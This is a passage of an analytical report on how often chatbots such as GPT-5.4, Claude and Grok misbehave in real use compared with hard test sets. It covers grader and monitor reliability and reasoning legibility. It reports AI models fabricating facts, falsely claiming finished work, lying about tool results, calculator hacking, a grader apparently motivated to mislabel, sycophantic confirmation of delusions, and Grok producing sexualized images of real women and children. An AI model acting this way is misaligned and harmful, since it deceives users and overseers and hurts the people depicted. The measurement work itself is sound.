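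If half of the internal dataset was deceptive, the monitor must have wrongly flagged about 20% of its honest conversations. In real use, the monitor flagged only 2.1% of GPT-5's replies in total, so its false-alarm rate there must have been far lower. So either the dataset had a different mix or its honest conversations were unusually hard to judge. If the monitor's 81% precision and 84% recall held in real use, false alarms and missed deceptions would nearly cancel, and the true rate would be about 2.0%. If it instead caught 84% of deceptive replies but wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, the true rate would be about 1.3%.

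Very low published rates are somewhat reassuring about false alarms. Williams and colleagues measured unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns. Even if every label was wrong, the false-alarm rate was below 0.004%, far below the 0.1% in the example. But the labels could still be mostly wrong, and a low count doesn't show how many failures the grader missed.

Using the same grader on two models helps compare them only if it makes the same errors on both, which isn't guaranteed. In tests on representative prompts, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details from conversations, which is done to protect users, creates false alarms in this category and may affect the two models differently.

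The same caution applies to forecasts, because Williams and colleagues use the same graders to predict a rate before release and to measure it afterward. If the two figures agree, the forecast correctly predicted the graders' later measurement, but the graders could be wrong both times.

Human judgment isn't a perfect standard either. OpenAI had people check a grader that looks for factual errors, and they agreed with it about 75% of the time. After examining the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

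### What the samples leave out

Even a perfect grader can't count misbehavior in traffic that is missing from the sample. Besides the exclusions already mentioned, Williams and colleagues leave OpenAI employees and the coding agent Codex out of their main sample. Anthropic's published usage results from Clio cover only the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, although its safety staff also run Clio on some API traffic, meaning requests from other companies' software.

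Williams and colleagues don't estimate which way the omissions push their rates. The nature of the missing traffic suggests some possibilities:

| Traffic left out | How the omission could bias a rate for all use |
|---|---|
| Users who opted out | Too low for disallowed content if people opt out because they discuss sensitive subjects, or too high if they are mostly cautious professionals |
| Temporary chats | Too low for disallowed content if people use them for requests they don't want saved |
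| Business accounts | Too high for disallowed content if people behave better at work, but too low for false claims of finished work if their tasks are harder |
| API customers | Too high if most requests are routine jobs such as sorting emails, or too low if many come from automated abuse or apps with weak safeguards |
| File attachments | Too low for fabrication if models misread files or invent their contents |
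| Coding agents | Too low for misaligned behavior if long tasks give models more chances to cut corners |

Some evidence supports the concern about attachments. When OpenAI asked models about images it had removed, the earlier model o3 answered deceptively 87% of the time, and GPT-5's reasoning model 9% of the time. People who upload files may run into related failures, which a sample without attachments would miss.

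A new model can also reduce misbehavior more for some groups of users than for others. In early tests on real traffic, OpenAI found that sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, was 69% less common with GPT-5's main chat model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. A sample from only one group would have missed this small difference.

The sampling method can change the measured rate of misbehavior, even within the same traffic. For some analyses, Anthropic sampled Claude's replies and kept one per conversation, which made long conversations more likely to be included. For others, it gave every conversation the same chance. If misbehavior is more common in long conversations, the first method will produce a higher rate.

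What a model writes can also differ from what reaches the user. OpenAI says its estimates for GPT-5.5 cover the model's output without the company's other safeguards, so it expects users to encounter less disallowed content than the estimates suggest.

### Reliance on readable reasoning

Some definitions of misbehavior depend on the model's apparent knowledge. Williams and colleagues count a "fabricated fact" only when a model presents something as true after its reasoning indicated that it was false.

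Researchers repeated part of their work on public chats, with and without the model's reasoning, to see how much graders depend on it. Their estimates of misaligned behavior were off by an average factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish how much accuracy graders lose. Any loss probably varies by category, because some lies are obvious from the conversation alone, such as ChatGPT's promise to keep working after its reply ends.

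A bigger worry is that later models may reason less openly. They might skip important steps, write in ways people can't follow, or learn to hide what they intend. The measured rate of deception could then fall even if behavior didn't improve. OpenAI already acknowledges that deception is much harder to study in models without readable reasoning.

OpenAI found GPT-5.5's reasoning about as easy to monitor, on average, as that of earlier GPT-5 models. When told to change how it reasoned, for instance by avoiding certain words, the model succeeded in only 0.2% of very long reasoning traces, which suggests that it would struggle to disguise its thinking. But in one set of health questions, the model became more likely to choose the patient's own diagnosis, even though its reasoning treated that diagnosis warily and didn't cite it as evidence. OpenAI concluded that the reasoning had become a less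 faithful guide to what the model was doing.

### Developers grading their own models

OpenAI uses GPT-5 to grade other GPT-5 models, and Anthropic uses Claude to summarize and score conversations with Claude. Models from the same family may share blind spots. If neither the chatbot nor the grader recognizes a piece of advice as dangerous, the advice won't be counted. A grader may also have a motive to mislabel something, as Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to have when its labels would affect training.

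The companies also choose the definitions, the sample and the results they publish, and they benefit commercially from low rates. This doesn't mean they manipulate the figures. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their predictions before looking at GPT-5.4's results, and they disclosed mistakes they found later. One was a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7. Correcting it made their forecasting method look worse. Without the private data, an outsider would have had little chance of noticing the error.

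Outside testers usually get access to a model, not to its users' conversations. Microsoft's red team, for example, ran nearly a million adversarial conversations against GPT-5's reasoning model. With this kind of access, outsiders can find failures and compare models, but they can't verify how often a model misbehaves in private conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest public chat collections as a partial substitute. To check the published rates directly, an auditor would need permission to read a random sample of the original conversations, including ones the grader had marked harmless.

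## How often ordinary conversations go wrong

Some of the most detailed public figures on ordinary chatbot use come from Williams and colleagues at OpenAI. They sampled about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version of the model that reasons before it answers. Anthropic has studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, but looked instead for ones that could distort what users believe, value or do.

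### Dishonesty and disallowed content in ChatGPT

The table gives the number of failures per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4 Thinking and its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Thinking. It leaves out the category for replies in which the model reasons that it is being evaluated, which isn't a failure in itself.

| What the grader looks for | Type | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts: presenting something as true when the model's reasoning indicates it isn't | Misaligned | 267.7 | 322.3 |
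| Misrepresented work completion: claiming to have finished a task or answered a question without doing so | Misaligned | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Concealed uncertainty: presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | Misaligned | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools: misstating what a tool returned, or inventing it | Misaligned | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content that the rules forbid | Disallowed | 88.7 | 110.2 |
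| Harassment | Disallowed | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | Disallowed | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | Misaligned | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences, possessions or contacts | Misaligned | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance | Disallowed | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Confirmation hacking: asking needless questions instead of doing the task | Misaligned | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | Disallowed | 25.0 | 15.9 |
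| Graphic violence | Disallowed | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | Disallowed | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | Disallowed | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Claiming to work in the background | Misaligned | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | Disallowed | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | Disallowed | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | Disallowed | 5.1 | 3.7 |

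Dishonesty is much more common than disallowed content. GPT-5.4's four most frequent failures are all ways of misleading the user, and fabricated facts alone (322 per 100,000 turns) outnumber all eleven kinds of disallowed content combined (about 312). The eight kinds of misaligned behavior add up to about 1,131 per 100,000 turns. These totals can count the same reply more than once, so by the graders' count, at most about 1.1% of turns contained misaligned behavior and at most about 0.3% contained disallowed content.

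A ChatGPT user who sends 25 messages a week gets about 1,300 replies a year. If GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote all of them, an average user could expect about four fabricated facts and three false claims that work was finished each year, but unsafe help with self-harm only about once every 20 years. Few people will match this average, because failures are concentrated among some users.

The ranking shows how often users encounter each kind of misbehavior, which depends on how often the opportunity arises as well as on what the model is inclined to do. Almost any factual question gives a model a chance to make something up, but few conversations give it a chance to write extremist propaganda. If one turn in 2,000 concerned suicide or self-harm, GPT-5.4's rate of 3.7 failures per 100,000 turns would mean that it failed in about 7% of those turns.

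Rare failures can do the most harm, and their rates are the hardest to measure precisely. In a sample of 700,000 replies, a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 is about 26 cases, so chance alone could easily move the measured rate by a third in either direction.

The table excludes honest mistakes. OpenAI measures factual errors separately and found that, on prompts representative of ChatGPT use, GPT-5's reasoning model made a major factual error in 78% fewer replies than o3 did.

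### Changes from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4

OpenAI's models have become less likely to help with wrongdoing in ordinary use, but more likely to produce offensive content. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the combined rate for help with violent and non-violent wrongdoing fell from 66 to 27 per 100,000 turns. Meanwhile, harassment nearly doubled from 32 to 63, hate rose from 11 to 39, and sexual content involving minors rose from 2.4 to 12.3. The rates did not change steadily. Hate more than tripled with GPT-5.1, halved with GPT-5.2 and then doubled again.

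These changes may come partly from users. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, though the largest changes tended to come between models. OpenAI also adjusts a model's standing instructions after release, which makes the causes harder to separate.

Replaying old conversations with a new model holds the users' side constant, which helps separate changes in the model from changes in how people use it. The rate of lying about tools rose from 65 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 continued conversations that people had started with GPT-5.2, the rate was 198, so most of the increase seems to come from the model. The rate of emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 in real use but was only 10.6 in the replayed conversations. Either people had begun to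 have different conversations with ChatGPT, or the replay failed to reproduce something that affects the rate.

### An earlier, broader measure of deception

OpenAI's August 2025 figures for deception are much higher. The reasoning monitor described in the previous section flagged roughly one in 21 replies from o3 and one in 48 from a near-final version of GPT-5's reasoning model.

A rate of 2.1% is 2,100 per 100,000 replies, almost twice the total for all eight kinds of misaligned behavior in GPT-5.4. The difference doesn't show that deception halved between the two models, because OpenAI had changed what it counted. In 2025 it used one broad definition of deception, which covered any reply that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, so the figure combined minor cases with serious ones. Williams and colleagues gave their graders a separate, narrower definition for each behavior.

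The definition of deception can affect the figure. OpenAI counted GPT-5 as deceptive when it decided not to cite sources despite instructions to do so, and in many of these cases there were no relevant sources to cite. None of the later categories clearly covers this behavior, so a reply counted in 2025 might not count in 2026. The monitor and the sample of conversations also changed.

The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is sounder, because OpenAI used the same monitor on both. The result also fits with a change in training, in which OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't do tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, for instance because a tool was broken or an image was missing. When OpenAI sorted the flagged replies by type, every type except missing citations was less common with GPT-5 than with o3.

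### Figures for newer models

OpenAI has since released more capable models, and the rates for GPT-5.4 may not apply to them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Challenging Prompts, which don't measure ordinary use. OpenAI also simulated Astra's deployment on coding tasks from its own staff, and monitors flagged serious misbehavior in 0.063% of tasks. Those tasks were professional programming inside one company, so the result doesn't describe the public's use of ChatGPT.

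OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain evidence of misbehavior, so graders may undercount Astra's fabrications. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behavior whenever it uses tools for outside customers. This monitoring could eventually provide rates of such behavior for some of the traffic that the GPT-5.4 sample left out.

### Conversations that could mislead Claude's users

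Some harm builds up over a conversation instead of appearing in a single reply. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such harm in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. About 60% of them used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. Anthropic gives the example of someone going through a rough patch in a relationship who asks whether their partner is manipulative. If Claude confirms this without question, the user may come to believe something false. If it tells the user to put self-protection ahead of communication, it may displace the user's own values. If it writes a confrontational message and the user sends it unchanged, they may later regret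 it.

To find such conversations, Sharma and colleagues first used a small Claude model to filter out conversations that had little relevance to the question, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user showed malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table shows the scale and Anthropic's approximate figures for how often each level occurred.

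| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude flatters the user or lets a minor factual error pass (1 in 60) | Claude validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information (1 in 245) | Claude confirms delusions or gives fabricated information (1 in 1,300) |
| Value judgment distortion | The user sometimes asks for Claude's opinion on values but keeps authority (1 in 70) | The user regularly treats Claude as the judge of right and wrong (1 in 210) | The user systematically hands moral judgment to Claude (1 in 2,100) |
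| Action distortion | The user asks for direction on minor decisions (1 in 47) | The user delegates some significant decisions or actions (1 in 113) | The user delegates many decisions in different areas of life (1 in 6,000) |

Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common severe form, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily at the same rate.

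The severe rates depend heavily on how the grader separates moderate cases from severe ones. The grader, Opus 4.5, came within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but a one-level error could turn a moderate case into a severe one. For reality distortion, moderate cases are about five times as common as severe ones. If the grader wrongly rated a tenth of the moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up around half of the severe count. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their rates as precise. The initial screening lowers the rates slightly, because it missed just over 10% of the relevant conversations with moderate or severe ratings.

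Anthropic's severe rate for reality distortion is higher than OpenAI's 5.2 per 100,000 turns for reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, but these figures can't show whether Claude or ChatGPT is more likely to encourage a delusion. Anthropic counted whole conversations, some with dozens of exchanges, and its severe level also includes fabricated information. The companies also have different users.

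The rate varies widely with the subject of the conversation. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, although the figure is nearer 9.5% in a chart in Anthropic's summary. The rate was roughly 5% for healthcare and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. The overall average is low partly because so many people use Claude to write code, and a companion app built on the same model could have a much higher rate.

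### How these conversations unfold

Claude led users into false beliefs much more often by agreeing too readily with what they already thought than by inventing something, which was rare. In one group of conversations, people described ordinary events such as technical glitches as evidence that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude replied with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users then built on these replies with more elaborate claims. Most conversations with potential for reality distortion escalated in this way.

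Conversations about values and actions were usually steadier. When people asked whether they were in the wrong or whether their partner loved them, Claude confidently judged the people involved after hearing only one side. When others asked for messages to send to someone they were dating, Claude wrote the full text and sometimes told them how many hours to wait before sending it. Users seldom pushed back in either case.

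Sharma and colleagues also measured four conditions that could make people easier to influence: a crisis or other vulnerability, emotional attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Distortion was generally more common when these conditions were more severe. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the people most exposed to distortion are often the least able to cope with it.

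### Why potential isn't harm

Sharma and colleagues compare the disempowerment potential they measure to a doctor's position. A doctor always has the potential to disempower a patient, because the doctor controls access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands the illness. Whether disempowerment occurs depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's best interest, as the patient sees it. Similarly, someone who lets Claude write a difficult email may get exactly the email they wanted. The scales for values and actions mostly record how much the user delegates, so a conversation can get a high rating even if Claude gave no bad advice.

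For conversations with moderate or severe potential, the researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as users acting on false beliefs or saying they regretted following Claude's advice. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations and of action distortion in 0.018%. They found no cases of value judgment distortion. About one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion showed signs that it had happened.

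Some of these users seem to have been seriously affected. People who had come to believe conspiracy theories ended relationships, confronted supposed conspirators or moved home. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me".

The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because many people never return to the same conversation to report what happened, and those with false beliefs may not know that anything is wrong. That seems right for regret, but the figures for false beliefs could instead be too high. A user who writes "you've opened my eyes" may have learned something true, and a grader that sees only the conversation can't always check. Anthropic describes the evidence as reasonable but not confirmed. It suggests interviewing users in future work, which would help establish how many were harmed.

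### Users often like these conversations

Claude.ai users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 rated interactions and found that, for all three kinds of distortion, those with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't their own, but users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly.

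OpenAI's search for falling sentiment would probably miss such people. But the ratings don't prove that people prefer to be misled, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

High ratings could also affect later models. Developers often train a "preference model" to predict which replies people will like, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Selecting the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. So the preference model didn't strongly favor disempowering replies, but training on its scores probably wouldn't remove them either.

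The rated conversations also suggest that the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping at the release. It also rose within the high-risk subjects, so a shift toward personal topics can't explain the whole increase.

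The rise may also have come from users growing more comfortable telling Claude about their problems, or from more vulnerable people starting to leave ratings. Better models could have caused part of it too. If they make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may leave ratings to complain about broken code, and personal conversations would then make up a larger share of those rated. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next, which makes it less likely that the models simply got worse. The data can't separate these causes, and the trend may not hold for all use because it comes only from conversations that people chose to rate.

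### Grok's sexualized images

Harm in ordinary use can be common. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter pictures. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for editing photos of real people, according to The Independent. Many people used it to make women and children in photos appear undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses.

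Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Interest surged after Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini.

Users got these images through plain requests, without elaborate tricks. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, describes teenagers who posted pictures of themselves and strangers who replied asking Grok to change the teenagers' clothes or pose. Grok complied in all the cases the report lists. The requests were hostile to the people in the photos, but they were ordinary use in that real users made them through a feature working as X had offered it.

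Because Grok posted the images publicly, outsiders could count them without access to xAI's data. The New York Times, AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online abuse, each made an estimate.

| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 | 20,000, collected without a content filter |
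| Dates of the images | 1–7 January | 29 December–8 January | 25 December–1 January |
| What counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of men, women or children | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million | About 3 million of 4.6 million | None |

All three used AI to classify the images. Conger and colleagues used one model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud used a Google model and confirmed the main proportions by looking through 100 images.

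The CCDH estimate of the total has the best sampling method, because it comes from a random sample covering the whole surge. The group classed 12,995 of its 20,000 images (65%) as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With a sample that large, chance would move that share by less than one percentage point. The definition of "sexualized" affects the estimate far more. CCDH counted images of anyone in revealing clothing, including swimwear, while the New York Times figure is deliberately conservative and covers only women.

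CCDH also found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and used that count to estimate a total of more than 23,000. This number is less certain because it depends on so few images. Random variation alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more error.

None of these figures measures how many images were made without consent. CCDH didn't assess that, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, and some people may have edited photos of themselves. It is also unclear how many images broke the company's rules at the time. X said it had zero tolerance for non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content, but it didn't say until mid-January that it would stop users from prompting Grok's account for images of real people in bikinis and similar clothing.

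The shares also cover only images, so they can't be compared with the rates for ChatGPT or Claude. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok asked for an image. If each of those requests produced a single image, pictures of people in minimal attire would have followed about 13% of the mentions, not 53%. That is still over a hundred times GPT-5.4's rate for disallowed sexual content. Much of the difference probably comes from what people asked for and what X allowed, so it is weak evidence of how the underlying models would compare on the same requests.

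X cut the number of images sharply on 8 January by limiting the feature to paying users. After the mid-January restrictions, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private and outsiders couldn't count them.

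## How the two rates compare for the same model

The two rates can be compared directly for GPT-5.4 Thinking because OpenAI measured both on the same nine kinds of disallowed content. Williams and colleagues report how often the model failed on Challenging Prompts, the test sets of real prompts that earlier models answered badly, and in ChatGPT traffic in March 2026.

### GPT-5.4 on difficult prompts and in traffic

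| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures in traffic (share of all turns) | Test rate divided by traffic rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.0137% | about 1,230 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 1.3% | 0.0037% | about 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.0634% | about 330 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 0.0123% | about 280 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 0.0159% | about 180 |
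| Hate | 5.7% | 0.0390% | about 146 |
| Sexual content that the rules forbid | 6.7% | 0.1102% | about 61 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.0114% | higher in traffic |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0046% | higher in traffic |

In seven categories, the model failed 61 to 1,230 times as often on the test as in real conversations. In the other two, it passed every test prompt but occasionally failed in real conversations.

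The largest ratio depends on very few failures. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts each test contains, but the graphic violence scores in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 65. If the test has 65 prompts, GPT-5.4's 16.9% failure rate means it failed 11. A true rate anywhere from about 10% to 28% could produce 11 failures by chance, so the ratio could be from roughly 700 to 2,000.

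Small tests also make the two reversals less surprising. The extremism scores in the same document are consistent with a test of 53 prompts. A model that failed on 5% of such prompts would have about a 7% chance of passing all 53, so a score of 0.0% doesn't show that GPT-5.4 handles difficult prompts about extremism better than ordinary ones. The traffic sample was large enough to detect much rarer failures, since a rate of 4.6 per 100,000 turns implies about 32 failures in the sample.

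Part of the gap also has nothing to do with how difficult the prompts are. Every prompt in the harassment test gives the model an opportunity to harass someone, while the traffic rate counts all turns, including requests for recipes and help with spreadsheets. If failures happen only in turns that touch on the subject, then:

traffic rate = share of turns on the subject × failure rate in those turns

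Suppose 1% of ChatGPT turns gave the model an opportunity to produce harassment. GPT-5.4 would then have failed in 6.3% of those turns, compared with 21% on the test. The difficulty of the test prompts would account for a factor of about three, and the rarity of the subject for a factor of 100. Williams and colleagues don't report how many turns involved each subject, so nobody outside OpenAI can separate the two effects.

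### Why choosing past failures raises the rate

OpenAI introduced these tests because, by August 2025, its recent models scored close to perfectly on its standard test for disallowed content, and it wanted a harder one that could still show differences between models. The new tests use real conversations in several languages, often with many turns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also calls them "Production Benchmarks", so a reader could easily mistake them for a sample of production traffic.

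An invented example shows how much this kind of selection can raise a failure rate. Suppose users send a model 100,000 prompts. The model has a 0.1% chance of failing on each of 99,000 prompts and a 50% chance on each of the other 1,000. It fails about 600 times, a rate of 0.6%. The developer then turns those 600 prompts into a test. About 500 of them come from the difficult group, so the same model fails about 250 times on the test. That is a rate of 42%, 70 times the original.

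In the notation used earlier, where P(c) is a context's share of traffic and m(c) is the model's chance of failing there, a test made from a model's own failures gives that model an expected rate of:

test rate = Σ P(c) × m(c)² / Σ P(c) × m(c)

Testing a model on prompts it has failed before raises its failure rate more when its failures cluster in a few contexts. If the model in the example had the same 0.6% chance of failing on every prompt, it would fail on 0.6% of the test too.

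A later model can score better because of how the test prompts were selected. Suppose the successor also fails on 0.6% of prompts overall, but its 1,000 difficult prompts are different ones. It would fail on only about 0.2% of the test. Someone who compared 42% with 0.2% would conclude that the developer had almost eliminated the problem, even though users would encounter as many failures as before.

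Real models share many of their weaknesses, so the effect is usually smaller. But OpenAI describes a version of it in its safety document for GPT-6 Astra. The company tested Astra on attacks that other models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of these attacks than Astra did, which OpenAI says is expected given how it obtained the prompts.

### Why one conversion factor won't work

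OpenAI uses a fixed conversion factor for one test, which checks for gender stereotypes by comparing a model's answers to users with typically male and female names. OpenAI chose prompts that it considers about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the score by 10 to estimate the bias in normal use. Dividing GPT-5.4's harassment score by 10 would also give an estimate, 2.1%, but that is about 33 times the harassment rate in ordinary traffic.

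Giving each category its own conversion factor wouldn't help much either, because the ratio can change from one model to the next. For hate, the test rate was about 1,030 times the traffic rate with GPT-5, 420 times with GPT-5.1, 120 times with GPT-5.2 and 146 times with GPT-5.4. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on the test fell by half while the rate in traffic more than tripled. The ratio for graphic violence was steadier, at about 800 to 1,280. A ratio can also change without any change in the model, because users affect the traffic rate.

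Williams and colleagues tried a more flexible method. For each category, they fitted a line relating the test scores of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to those models' rates in traffic, then used it to estimate GPT-5.4's rate from its test score. Seven of the nine estimates were within a factor of about two of the actual rate. The other two were for categories in which GPT-5.4 had passed every prompt, so its score couldn't fall any further, however often users ran into the problem. The estimate for non-violent wrongdoing was 0.7 per 100,000 turns, against 11.4 in traffic, and the one for extremism was 0.1, against 4.6.

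Changes in scoring also make the two rates hard to compare. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 failed on 7.7% of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but in OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5, the figure for GPT-5.2 is 0.7%. The test rate is therefore about 580 times the traffic rate using the first figure, or about 50 times using the second. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8% of harassment prompts and 13.2% of hate prompts. By July, OpenAI had merged the two categories, and GPT-5.5 failed on none of the prompts in the merged category.

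OpenAI's traffic estimates also changed. In April, it forecast that about 56 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.5 would break its harassment rules. In July, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of this drop probably reflects changes in measurement, because OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment between the two models when it assessed both with its new method. OpenAI warns readers not to compare test scores across its safety documents, and the same caution should apply to any ratio that combines a test score from one document with a traffic rate from another.

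For dishonesty, the gap is much smaller. GPT-5's reasoning model gave deceptive replies in 17% of coding tasks it couldn't complete, 11% of questions it had to answer with broken browsing tools, and 9% of questions about missing images. OpenAI's monitor flagged 2.1% of the model's replies as deceptive in conversations representative of real use, so the test rates were only about four to eight times as high. This is probably partly because broken tools and impossible requests also occur in ordinary work. The broad definition of deception OpenAI used at the time would also have raised the 2.1% figure.

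### OpenAI's mental-health update

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies or advising on the approach. OpenAI trained the model to notice signs of distress, avoid endorsing delusions, and direct people to crisis lines and to the people in their lives.

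OpenAI's report on the update, published later that month, contains two kinds of figures that are easy to confuse. One kind describes users. The company estimated that 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal plans or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. With 700 million weekly users, 0.15% is over a million people. Like the company's estimates for psychosis and emotional reliance, this is an estimate of how many people may need a careful answer, and it doesn't measure how well the model responded to them.

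The other kind describes how ChatGPT responded. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards were 65% less common in traffic involving severe mental-health symptoms than with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. The estimated fall was also 65% for self-harm and suicide, and about 80% for emotional reliance. OpenAI published only these changes, not how common such replies were before or after, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 20% of these conversations to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

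The later figures for GPT-5.4 can fill this gap only if we assume that 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, still showed signs of suicidal thoughts. By the calculation in the previous section, the model would then have failed in about 7% of its replies to those messages, compared with 1.3% on Challenging Prompts. The ratio of 350 in the table would come entirely from how rarely the subject arises, and the "hard" prompts would be easier than the ordinary ones.

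But the same calculation for emotional reliance gives an impossible failure rate of 107%. GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy reliance in 32.1 of every 100,000 turns, while OpenAI estimated in October that 30 of every 100,000 messages (0.03%) showed signs of heightened attachment. The two sets of figures cover different months, models and definitions, and a chatbot can encourage reliance in someone who has shown no sign of it. The 7% for self-harm may be just as wrong. Developers could settle the matter by publishing failure rates for only the conversations in which a subject comes up.

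### Improvement on hard tests and in traffic

A test that exaggerates how often a model fails could still measure improvement correctly. OpenAI has published enough figures to check this for several behaviors. The table compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 on mental health, GPT-4o and GPT-5's main chat model on sycophancy, and o3 and GPT-5's reasoning model on deception.

| Behavior | Result on the hard test, before and after | Fall on the test | Estimated fall in traffic |
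|---|---|---|---|
| Poor replies to severe mental-health symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Poor replies about self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Poor replies involving emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |
| Sycophancy | a score of 0.145 to 0.052 | 64% | 69% for free users, 75% for paying users |
| Deception in impossible coding tasks | 47% to 17% | 64% | 56% for deception of all kinds |
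| Deception when browsing tools are broken | 61% to 11% | 82% | 56% for deception of all kinds |
| Deception about missing images | 87% to 9% | 90% | 56% for deception of all kinds |

Every behavior became less common both on the tests and in traffic, but some of the tests showed a much larger improvement. For severe mental-health symptoms, about a tenth of the original failures remained on the test and about a third remained in traffic. For emotional reliance, 6% remained on the test and 20% in traffic.

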